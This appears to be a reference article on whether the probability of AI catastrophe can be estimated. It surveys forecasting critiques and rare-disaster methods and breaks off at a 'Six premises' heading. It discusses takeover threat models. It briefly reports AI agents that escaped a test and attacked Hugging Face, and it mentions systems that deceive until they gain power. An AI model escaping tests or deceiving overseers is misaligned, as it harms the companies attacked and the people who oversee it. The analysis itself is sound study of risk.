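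| Such agents are able to take over | 50% |
| No well-behaved AI stops them | 15% |

The product of the five steps is about 0.9%. The reader then cut this to roughly 1 in 10,000, arguing that the idea resembles the beliefs of doomsday cults and that detailed predictions about the distant future tend to fail. That adjustment, a factor of about a hundred, lowered the estimate more than any of the five steps did, and no calculation supported it.

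The numbers were still useful, because another reader could see where she disagreed. Someone who accepts the rest of the table but puts the third step at 60% gets 2.8%. The two readers then know to argue about how often training produces harmful aims, though neither has shown that her own figure is right.

The blogger Scott Alexander has long defended invented statistics of this sort. Titotal illustrates the argument with the population of Tanzania. Someone who has never looked it up still knows that it is more than ten and less than a trillion, so even a rough guess tells others something. Titotal replies that made-up numbers are usually poor estimates, and that a population at least has sensible limits. The probability of extinction could be 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 billion, and everyday knowledge can't rule out a wildly wrong guess.

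The manager at Metaculus also argued that people who avoid numbers will forecast in words, which are ambiguous. When Richards Heuer, a former intelligence analyst, asked 23 NATO officers what various expressions of likelihood meant to them, their answers differed widely. Narayanan and Kapoor think numbers are no clearer to most audiences. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower, or 0.015%.

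Numbers do have one advantage over words, which is that they make inconsistent beliefs easier to detect, as the manager's own example unintentionally shows. Someone puts AI catastrophe at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down the American power grid for a day. She would raise her estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These beliefs are inconsistent, because the possibility of the attack alone contributes 1% × 0.1%, or 1 in 100,000, to her present estimate, which is ten times the figure she gave. If she had said only that catastrophe was very unlikely and that an attack would worry her, nobody could have found the mistake. Correcting it would not guarantee that her estimates were close to the truth.

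### Forecasters F and G

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that forecasters who can't explain their figures can be judged by their track records instead, even setting aside whether skill at predicting elections carries over to AI. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and another at one in a million. The first might have the better record because she is slightly more accurate on everyday questions, even though she overstates rare dangers by a factor of 10,000.

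Narayanan and Kapoor make the problem precise with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. In both sets the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and both forecasters know them. F always states the true probability. G does the same except that she never goes below 1%, so if an event has a 0.2% chance she says 1%. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of the better average logarithmic score, and a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

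The numbers are so large because G's mistake costs her so little. On a question with a true probability *p* below 1%, her expected loss under the logarithmic score is

*p* ln(*p* / 0.01) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*) / 0.99).

This loss averages 0.0025 over the range from 0 to 1%. Only one question in a hundred falls in that range, so her average loss over all questions is 0.000025. But luck moves each forecaster's score by about 0.5 from one question to the next. Since F and G answer different questions, their luck doesn't cancel, and averaging it out takes an enormous number of questions.

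Narayanan and Kapoor used a rule of thumb that leaves out constant factors. The other figures in this table are this reference's own calculations and include those factors.

| Questions that F and G answer | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, rule of thumb | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, with constants | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same questions | 110,000–140,000 | 80,000–100,000 |
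| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100–1,400 | 800–1,000 |

With different questions, the problem is worse than they thought, since the constants raise the requirement about twentyfold under the logarithmic score and double it under the Brier score. But forecasting tournaments normally give everyone the same questions, and then the requirement falls dramatically. F and G give identical answers whenever the true probability is 1% or more, so on those questions their scores are identical too, and all the luck cancels. Only the remaining 1% of questions can separate them. (The lower end of each range treats luck as following a bell curve, and the upper end allows for the fact that a few rare events dominate the result.)

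The last row can be understood without a scoring rule. If F and G both answer 1,400 questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly below 1%, about seven of the events will happen. G gave 1% on every question, which amounts to predicting 14. A larger exaggeration shows up after fewer questions. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated dangers that are really one-in-a-million, almost certainly none will happen, and there would have been only a 5% chance of none happening if her 1% had been right.

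So a habit of overestimating rare events is detectable in principle, and it is feasible to ask a thousand questions about rare events. Organisers could ask whether each of a thousand companies will go bankrupt this month, although the answers would have to be fairly independent, and a financial crisis could bankrupt many companies together. It is harder to find relevant questions. A forecaster might be excellent on bankruptcies and still overestimate the probability of AI catastrophe a thousandfold, and nobody has a thousand resolved questions that resemble AI catastrophe. This is the reference class problem again, and the thought experiment adds much less to it than the figures of a hundred million and a trillion suggest.

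### Reasons to expect inflated estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful will naturally take its dangers seriously. They think a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment among people who work on AI safety. Professional forecasters overlap with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and many of whose members worry about AI. Election forecasters who shared a bias would discover it after a few elections, but forecasters of AI extinction have no such results to check their estimates against.

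Titotal describes how one guess can spread. A prominent thinker gives a 5% estimate in a report, a few others anchor on it, and soon it looks like a community's moderate position. If the same person had said 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position. This story is plausible, but it explains why estimates cluster, not whether they cluster too high. Titotal also lists biases that lower estimates, such as assuming that tomorrow will be like today.

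Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such biases exist, but find them less persuasive. They set them aside because people use high estimates to argue for restricting freedom, so those who offer such estimates should carry the burden of proof. Assigning the burden of proof provides no evidence about the size of the risk. A reader replied in the newsletter that you have to do the physics to find out whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and that listing physicists' biases can't tell you.

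One reason they give is that the logarithmic score penalizes a forecast of 0% so severely if the event happens that someone with a wide range of estimates should report the high end. The penalty is a good reason to avoid forecasting 0%, but their argument overstates the incentive. Under a proper scoring rule like this one, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the mean of her range, as they note elsewhere in the same essay, so reporting the high end would lower her expected score.

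Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written after the attack on Hugging Face, gives a different reason to be suspicious of probability estimates. Its two authors have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental catastrophe, and learned to distrust the assumptions behind precise-looking claims. They report that new risks usually turn out to look much like old ones. They still want companies and governments to prepare for the damage that AI can do as a tool. Their experience is relevant, but their argument from it is inductive and uses past technological alarms as its reference class. If animal extinctions are too unlike AI to support a high estimate, the same objection may apply to using past alarms about nuclear power to support a low one.

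### Thorstad on signal, noise and priors

The philosopher David Thorstad, who spent three years at an Oxford institute connected to effective altruism, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, he treats every forecast as a mixture of truth, random noise and bias. Forecasts about harder subjects contain more noise, and communities whose members talk mostly to each other add bias. When the share of truth is small, listeners should almost entirely ignore the forecast. Thorstad expects that people would instead take his own forecast seriously because he is an academic, so he prefers not to give one.

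Thorstad also objects to a pattern he calls "regression to the inscrutable". Researchers examined asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, and mostly concluded that these were unlikely to wipe out humanity. He says people then moved their concern to dangers that are much harder to study, such as engineered pandemics and future AI, instead of lowering their estimate of the total risk.

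It can be a mistake to keep the same total probability of catastrophe when some of the dangers behind it are ruled out. Suppose someone gives each of five independent dangers a 10% chance of destroying humanity this century. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. She then learns that four of them are harmless. If she keeps her total at 41%, she has to raise the fifth danger from 10% to 41% without having learned anything about it. She should leave it at 10%, which lowers the total to 10%.

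Thorstad thinks the fifth estimate should fall too. That follows if all five estimates had a common source, such as a habit of finding disaster stories convincing, because four failures are evidence against the habit. It doesn't follow if she had separate reasons for worrying about AI, and his opponents usually say they have such reasons. They would point out that people are deliberately making AI more capable, which isn't true of asteroids.

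The interviewers mention that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 6, and that Thorstad, when pressed on another occasion, gave a figure a couple of orders of magnitude lower. One of his reasons is that many species survive for millions of years. A species that lasts a million years survives 10,000 centuries, which suggests an extinction risk of about 0.01% per century. But Narayanan and Kapoor reject this animal reference class, and no species in it has built a machine that might become more intelligent than itself, so Thorstad's estimate needs the same kind of support as Ord's.

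He admits that when he calls a claim extraordinary, he means only that he finds it implausible, and that all of his disagreement with effective altruists comes down to priors, the probabilities people start with before they look at the evidence. Within an hour of discussion, both sides usually agree that there is little evidence. He then says the claims are crazy, they say the claims are plausible, and neither side has further reasons to offer. Narayanan and Kapoor describe much the same deadlock in a 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology, writing that contradictory worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them. If so, the lack of evidence is as much a problem for people who are confident that the risk is tiny as for people who are confident that it is large.

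### What governments owe the public

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government, unlike someone offering odds on the Kentucky Derby, must justify the forecasts it acts on, because in a liberal democracy the state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who act on a forecast must be able to explain it to the people who lose out as a result, and they can do so only if the forecaster has explained it to the officials. Their example is a ban on open models, which anyone can download and run. A government would have to persuade the many people and companies that benefit from such models to give up those benefits because of a speculative future risk.

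This is their best argument, because it doesn't require the risk to be low. It shows that "experts say 10%" is inadequate as a public justification. But officials could still defend a restriction without giving a probability, for example by citing the observed behaviour of AI systems. Governments also don't always put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous. People who might be harmed by somebody else's AI system could also reasonably reject the belief that it is safe.

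Another reader raised a practical problem with using p(doom) in policy. To judge a policy, officials need to know what would happen without it. Climate scientists can estimate warming if nobody cuts emissions, but AI companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product, so it's unclear what doing nothing about the risk would mean. A forecaster can still give separate probabilities with and without a specific law, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here. But a single p(doom) figure leaves out that comparison, which is what a legislator most needs.

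### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor developed their position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They still stand by the earlier piece and list it among their foundational essays in *At a glance*. The 2025 essay calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful aims of its own, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that we don't know whether the true risk is zero, and that research might tell us. They contrast it with nuclear war, where further research would probably not remove the uncertainty.

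A speculative risk can still be substantial. If the true risk is equally likely to be zero or 4%, the probability for now is 2%. To argue that the risk is low, Narayanan and Kapoor must also claim that companies will catch misaligned systems before giving them power. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it breaks traffic laws or steals, they argue, its makers will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusts it with important decisions. A system might behave well only until it has power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers already test for. The attack on Hugging Face partly fits this picture, since the agents misbehaved during a test, but they also got out of the test and attacked a real company.

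*AI Is Not Normal Technology* applies the reference class objection to the people who raised it, by disputing their comparison of AI with earlier technologies. Even if AI affects society gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI belongs in the same class as electricity or the internet.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a policy of resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if their view of AI is mistaken, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. In May 2026, in *AI as Normal Technology*, they added a test for stronger measures. A measure needs more justification if it responds to harms that haven't happened, restricts people who didn't cause them, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They accept that precaution is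 sometimes warranted, and they regard American export controls on chips as a modest intervention.

### Uncertainty in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2024 essay that nobody can estimate the risk, yet they end by saying that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. The first reader to comment on the essay asked how they could know that. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader thought that policies should also help if it is high.

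Alexander criticised a cruder version of this reasoning in a 2023 post, before the essay appeared. He called it the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the inference that everything will be fine because nobody can predict what AI will do. Another of the newsletter's readers imagined that we received reliable but vague news that aliens would arrive in 20 years. We would have no reference class and almost no theory, but it would be absurd to conclude that we needn't worry.

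Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit the fallacy outright, because they say that governments should act. They also have separate grounds for opposing restrictions, mainly that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create a single point of failure for society. But that is a prediction about an unprecedented policy for an unprecedented technology, so it needs the same scrutiny as a forecast of catastrophe. By 2025 they were more careful, acknowledging that nobody can be sure even whether a given policy helps or harms. They wrote that restrictions "might" make catastrophic risks worse, instead of "likely", as they had a year earlier.

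One of their recommendations still depends on an estimate they decline to give. They advise governments to cautiously pursue some measures that would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control, such as encouraging companies to release open models. A government that follows this advice is treating superintelligence as unlikely enough to justify the risk.

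## How probabilities of rare disasters are ordinarily justified

Surgeons, engineers and astronomers often need the probability of a disaster that they have never seen. They can infer an upper limit from how long it has gone without happening, extend a pattern from small events to large ones, break a possible accident into parts, or use a theory to show that the disaster can't occur. If the disaster would have killed everyone who could have recorded it, they also have to allow for that when they interpret the record. These methods have all produced useful estimates, but they can also be badly wrong.

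### Records with no disaster in them

A surgeon who has performed a new operation 300 times without a death can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the risk of death is no more than about 1%. If the true risk is *p*, the chance of *n* operations in a row without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. For 300 operations, 3/*n* is 1%, and if the risk were any higher, she would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no deaths. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths from keyhole operations. The rule works for more than about 30 cases, if the cases are independent and the risk stays the same.

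The rule gives only an upper limit, and a short record leaves that limit high. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss when Challenger broke up in January 1986. Even a risk of about 1 in 8 per flight was compatible with that record, but NASA's managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that at those odds NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' figure from flights alone.

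Feynman also objected to counting the earlier flights as plain successes. Hot gas had eroded rubber seals in the booster rockets, which the designers had never intended, and officials took each safe return as evidence that some erosion was acceptable. He compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper report that NASA later recalculated the odds of disaster as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. If those figures are right, the chance of completing the first 24 flights safely was only about 7%.

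In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall apply similar reasoning to human survival. If the annual risk of extinction is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long is one in a million, so they regard higher risks as almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000, the chance is one in ten, so they regard higher risks as unlikely. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the 1 in 87,000 limit to 1 in 870,000.

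These limits cover every natural hazard at once, including any that nobody has thought of. They are consistent with other evidence, such as the record of 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres seem to break the stricter limits, because a recent estimate puts them at one every 17,000 years. But eruptions of that size may not threaten the species. The most severe of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

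All of this assumes that the risk has not risen. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, so by the surgeons' rule our survival so far rules out only an annual extinction risk from them above 3.7%. The preceding 200,000 years can't lower that limit, because nobody then could have started a nuclear war. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply the same restriction to every hazard our ancestors did not face, including artificial general intelligence as a possible future one. The restriction also applies to Thorstad's argument from the lifespans of species.

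"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" suggests that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, though it acknowledges that this is far more speculative. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the paper's highest limit for natural risk (1 in 14,000 per year), but both numbers in that calculation are guesses.

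### From small events to large ones

Small earthquakes, fires and asteroid impacts are far more common than large ones. Researchers can plot how quickly the frequency falls as size increases, then extend the curve to sizes that nobody has seen. The curve is often close to a power law, in which the number of events per year of at least size *x* is

*N*(*x*) = *Cx*^(−α).

The constant *C* sets the overall frequency, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls as events get larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accidents killing at least 1,000 people happen once every ten years. If α is 1, accidents killing at least 100,000 are 100 times rarer and happen once in 1,000 years. If α is 1.5, they are 1,000 times rarer and happen once in 10,000 years. When extrapolating a hundredfold beyond the data, a modest difference in the exponent therefore changes the estimated risk tenfold.

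The same thing happens with real data. *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (2026) uses lunar impacts by objects a few centimetres across to estimate how often an object wider than 10 metres hits the Moon. The estimate is one impact every 14 years with an exponent of 2.28, but one every 140 years with an exponent of 2.70, which is taken from fireballs in the Earth's atmosphere.

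Asteroids are nonetheless the best case for this method, because astronomers can check its results. *Simulation of Sky Surveys with the Flyeye Telescope* (2019) gives a formula that Peter Brown and colleagues derived from records of fireballs in 2002. If *N* is the number of impacts on the Earth each year by objects at least *D* metres across, then

log₁₀ *N* = 1.568 − 2.70 log₁₀ *D*.

The records covered objects from about 1 to 10 metres across. For objects of 140 metres or more, the formula gives one impact every 17,000 years. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) gives one every 11,000 years, based on a simulation of five million asteroids in which three hit the Earth. The two estimates agree well, especially since two simulated hits instead of three would also have given about 17,000 years.

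The formula gives one impact every 3.4 million years for objects at least a kilometre wide, a hundred times wider than the largest in the fireball data. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate of one every 500,000 years. If that estimate is right, the extrapolation understates the frequency of these impacts by a factor of about seven. The stated margin of error of ±0.08 on the exponent accounts for a factor of only about 1.7.

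A likely reason is that no single exponent holds over the whole range. *The size distribution of Near Earth Objects larger than 10 meters* (2017) suggests that asteroids above around 100 to 200 metres are loose piles of rubble and smaller ones are solid rock, which would leave relatively few asteroids near the transition. A curve can also match the data for the wrong reason. Earlier researchers explained the number of fireballs by assuming more small asteroids. *NEOMOD 2* (2023) found fewer than they had assumed, but on orbits more likely to hit the Earth.

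Astronomers can find such errors because they also count large asteroids with telescopes and calculate their orbits from well-tested physics. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept asteroid estimates as an exception, because the system is purely physical and people have observed thousands of small impacts.

Terrorism offers many small events to extrapolate from, but no comparable physics to support the extrapolation. Titotal takes a power law that researchers fitted to the death tolls of more than 13,000 attacks and extends it to the whole human race, which gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction over 50 years. This extends the power law seven orders of magnitude beyond data that cover three. The exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period the data cover, and across seven orders of magnitude that difference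 changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion. Titotal sensibly advises readers not to take the figure seriously.

### Event trees and reactor safety

Nuclear engineers have no long record of small meltdowns to work from, but they can break a possible meltdown into failures of ordinary parts, such as pumps and valves, whose failure rates they know. An event tree starts with a mishap and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works.

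Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). Either of two emergency pumps can replace the lost water, and each fails 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000, and the reactor loses its cooling once in 10 million reactor-years. But if one in ten pump failures has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood, both fail about 1 time in 1,000. The accident is then about ten times more likely, even though each pump still fails 1 time in 100.

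The best-known study of this kind is the *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in October 1975. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, analysed two American reactors and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, doubted that the team could list every way for a reactor to fail or properly account for failures with a shared cause. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama earlier that year had illustrated the problem of shared causes. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to some cables, and the fire disabled much of a reactor's emergency cooling.

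The commission then appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in 1978. The group approved of the method but found that the study had greatly understated its margins of error, and could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later a core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a valve stuck open and operators, misreading the situation, cut the flow of emergency cooling water. The study's core-melt estimate was in doubt by then, but the study had used its trees to correctly identify small leaks and human error as major dangers, while regulators were more concerned about large pipes bursting.

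Power reactors around the world have now run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years, so the 1975 estimate implies about one core melt. Leaving out partial melts in a few early reactors, there have been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which damaged or destroyed five cores. If the estimate were right for every reactor, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 8%. The study covered only American designs, though, and Chernobyl's was very different. The United States has had one such accident in about 5,000 reactor-years, and under the estimate the chance of at least one was about 22%. The estimate was probably too low, but the record doesn't show that it was far off.

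At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded the backup generators and three cores melted. This was the two-pump example on a larger scale. An analyst can add a flood to the fault tree once she has thought of it, but noticing what is missing is harder. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed participants diagrams of why a car might fail to start, with some of the branches removed, and found that the participants were "quite insensitive" to the omissions.

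New machines have faults that only use reveals. Cross and Vesely's *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* found that new rockets fail much more often on their early flights than analysts predict, because analysts usually model a mature rocket whose early faults have been fixed. Experience alone doesn't remove faults. According to *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a NASA retrospective, the shuttle's risk barely fell over its first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. Estimates made after Challenger were far more realistic. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports that one study put the risk at 1 in 78 flights. The fleet lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68, though two losses are too few to confirm the estimate.

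### Safety arguments from theory

While building the first atomic bomb, physicists at Los Alamos wondered whether the explosion could fuse nitrogen in the air and ignite the whole atmosphere. They had no smaller cases to learn from, so they relied on theory. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a year after the first test. They compared the energy fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The losses were always greater, so any reaction would die out. They still asked for further work, because the argument was complex and had too little experimental support.

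The atmosphere did not ignite, but a later calculation from the same laboratory was wrong. In the Castle Bravo test of March 1954, the designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected a reaction involving lithium-7. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use this case to show that skilled people can make a serious modelling error even when they know that lives are at stake.

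Their main point is that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*)*P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|not *A*)*P*(not *A*).

Suppose a report estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. Multiplied together, those chances add a risk of one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the report's estimate. Nearly all of that total comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The same correction would hardly change an estimate of 10%.

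A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are not retracted. Sometimes the underlying theory is at fault, as when Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats its interior.

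The correction for possible errors in an argument has been applied to particle colliders, which critics feared might create a black hole or a form of "strange" matter that could consume the Earth. The main reply is that cosmic rays have produced similar collisions for billions of years, many at much higher energies, without destroying the Moon or stars. One study of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York used this argument to put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. But the study's argument needed about 30 steps. If each had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk.

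Physicists have sometimes given even smaller probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from its Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. Nobody can be nearly that sure that the argument behind such a number contains no mistake.

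The published review of that risk, by Mangano and Steven Giddings, is much better than the number. It gives three arguments, and the second and third each cover some of the cases in which the previous one fails. The first is that any black holes would evaporate almost at once. The second is that black holes that didn't evaporate should keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. The third is that, even if both of those arguments are wrong, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

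Independent arguments can greatly reduce the correction. If two of them each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other numbers from the example unchanged, the total risk falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. But the second argument adds little if both depend on the same mistaken theory.

When Ord presented the argument at a conference, Mangano objected, "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything," according to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance\* of Gotterdammerung*. Ord answered that the correction should apply only to experiments that threaten human existence, not to those whose results people can later put right. His reply explains when the correction is worth making, but the formula applies to any calculation. Ord's paper gives a better answer, using the example of dropping a pencil.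 Dropping it could not plausibly destroy the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel.

The weakest part of the correction is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues concede is the hardest term to estimate. A flawed proof of safety doesn't mean that the danger is real, since the conclusion may still be true for another reason. If this probability is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in their example falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. The formula shows that nobody should take the original estimate of one in a billion at face value, but the corrected figure of one in a million depends on a guess.

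### What survivors can observe

The Earth's survival is weaker evidence for the safety of colliders than it seems, because even if cosmic rays often destroyed planets, everyone able to consider the question would be living on a planet that had escaped. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the New York collider started running. The safety argument for that collider had overlooked the problem. Tegmark and Bostrom's own calculation accounted for it and put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

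Catastrophes severe enough to prevent observers from existing are missing from the records that observers can read. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow". For example, if a catastrophe strikes half of 1,000 planets with early human populations and wipes out the population on 90% of those it strikes, 500 planets escape and 50 are struck but recover. When scientists eventually appear on these 550 planets, only 50, or 9%, have a catastrophe in their past. Scientists who took 9% as the risk would underestimate the true risk of 50% more than fivefold.

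The main objection is that survival is itself evidence that the risk is low. In a safer group of 1,000 planets, where the catastrophe strikes only 10% and again wipes out 90% of the populations it strikes, 900 of the 910 surviving populations have a clean record, or 99%. Among those first 1,000 planets, the more dangerous group, it is 500 of 550, or 91%. Someone who takes her own existence for granted learns almost nothing from a clean record, because it is nearly as common among survivors in the dangerous group. But if she treats her existence as something that might not have happened, she should compare the 500 populations with the 900. The shadow then disappears, because a clean record favours the safer group by 1.8 to 1, the same ratio as if catastrophes never killed anyone.

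Defenders of the anthropic shadow reply that nobody can learn anything from the fact that they exist, because nobody could have observed the alternative. The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad counts against this. A prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired could not have observed her own death, but she has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Philosophers still disagree about whether her survival is comparable to our existence, since she existed before the shots.

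Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that the shadow has only a small effect on their own limits, even if it is real. Suppose that humans were likely to go extinct within 1,000 years and usually needed a million years to develop science. Most of the few populations that developed it would have done so unusually quickly, so their scientists would look back on about 1,000 years of history rather than 200,000. A long record is therefore still evidence of a low risk. In their simplest model, the correction raises the limits by less than a factor of two, however slowly science usually develops. The correction could be much larger if developing science always took nearly 200,000 years, but they consider that implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread elsewhere.

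Researchers can also use records that are little biased by the fact that humans survived, such as the fossils of other species. This bias, known as the anthropic shadow, is most serious for hazards that leave no such records.

### What the successful estimates share

Feynman's estimate of the failure risk for the shuttle's main engines shows how the ordinary methods work together. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in about 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those failures in the first half. Engineers studied each failure on test rigs and fixed many of the causes. Feynman guessed that at least one more surprise would occur in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so he put the risk from unknown faults at about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. NASA's engineers estimated the engines' total failure risk at 1 in 300, and its managers estimated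 it at 1 in 100,000.

He could make a reasonable estimate because there were many smaller failures to count and engineers could test the parts separately. Asteroid forecasts are reliable because small impacts are common and gravity will work the same way next century, so the past remains a good guide even though nobody can run an experiment. The cosmic-ray argument is persuasive mainly because cosmic rays have already produced the dangerous collision an enormous number of times under the same physical laws.

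The erosion of the space shuttle's seals shows why data on smaller events are not enough to estimate the probability of a disaster. NASA had measurements from earlier flights and a formula, fitted to data on a similar material, that predicted erosion from heat. Some data points were twice the predicted value and others were half, and nobody understood why erosion varied from flight to flight. Without a stable mechanism or tests that explained the variation, the formula gave no good reason to believe that erosion on the next flight would stay within the range of previous flights.

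## The case that AI catastrophe can be estimated like other risks

People who hold the continuity view think that forecasting AI catastrophe takes the same kind of reasoning a surgeon uses to judge a patient's risk. The patient may be older than her last 300, or have a heart condition that none of them had, but she still uses those operations to judge his risk and allows for the differences. Proponents of the view accept that AI catastrophe is further from past experience, but they see no point at which estimation becomes impossible.

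People who favor estimating the risk also argue that declining to estimate it doesn't avoid the decision. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at Open Philanthropy, points out that people's actions often express "bets" about the future even if they never make an explicit forecast. Suppose a town can spend $1 million on a wall that would prevent $50 million of damage from a flood. If the council cares only about expected costs, the wall is worth building when the chance of the flood is above 2%. A council that refuses to discuss the chance and doesn't build the wall is acting as if the chance were below 2%.

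This argument is sound, but it implies only an upper limit on the probability, because the council's decision fits 1.9% and one in a billion equally well. The council may also have had some other reason, such as a rule against borrowing.

For AI, a rough lower bound on the risk might be enough. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) use ordinary welfare economics to ask what a benevolent planner, acting for everyone, would pay to avoid human extinction after an AI takeover. They find that the planner would pay a great deal even if extinction is unlikely, and might give up the most advanced AI if nobody could reduce the risk to zero. The planner would accept more risk only if extra wealth kept making people better off without limit, since the hoped-for abundance could then outweigh extinction. If this is right, a government mainly needs to know that the risk isn't tiny,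 though it would still need separate evidence that a particular safety programme works.

### Six premises

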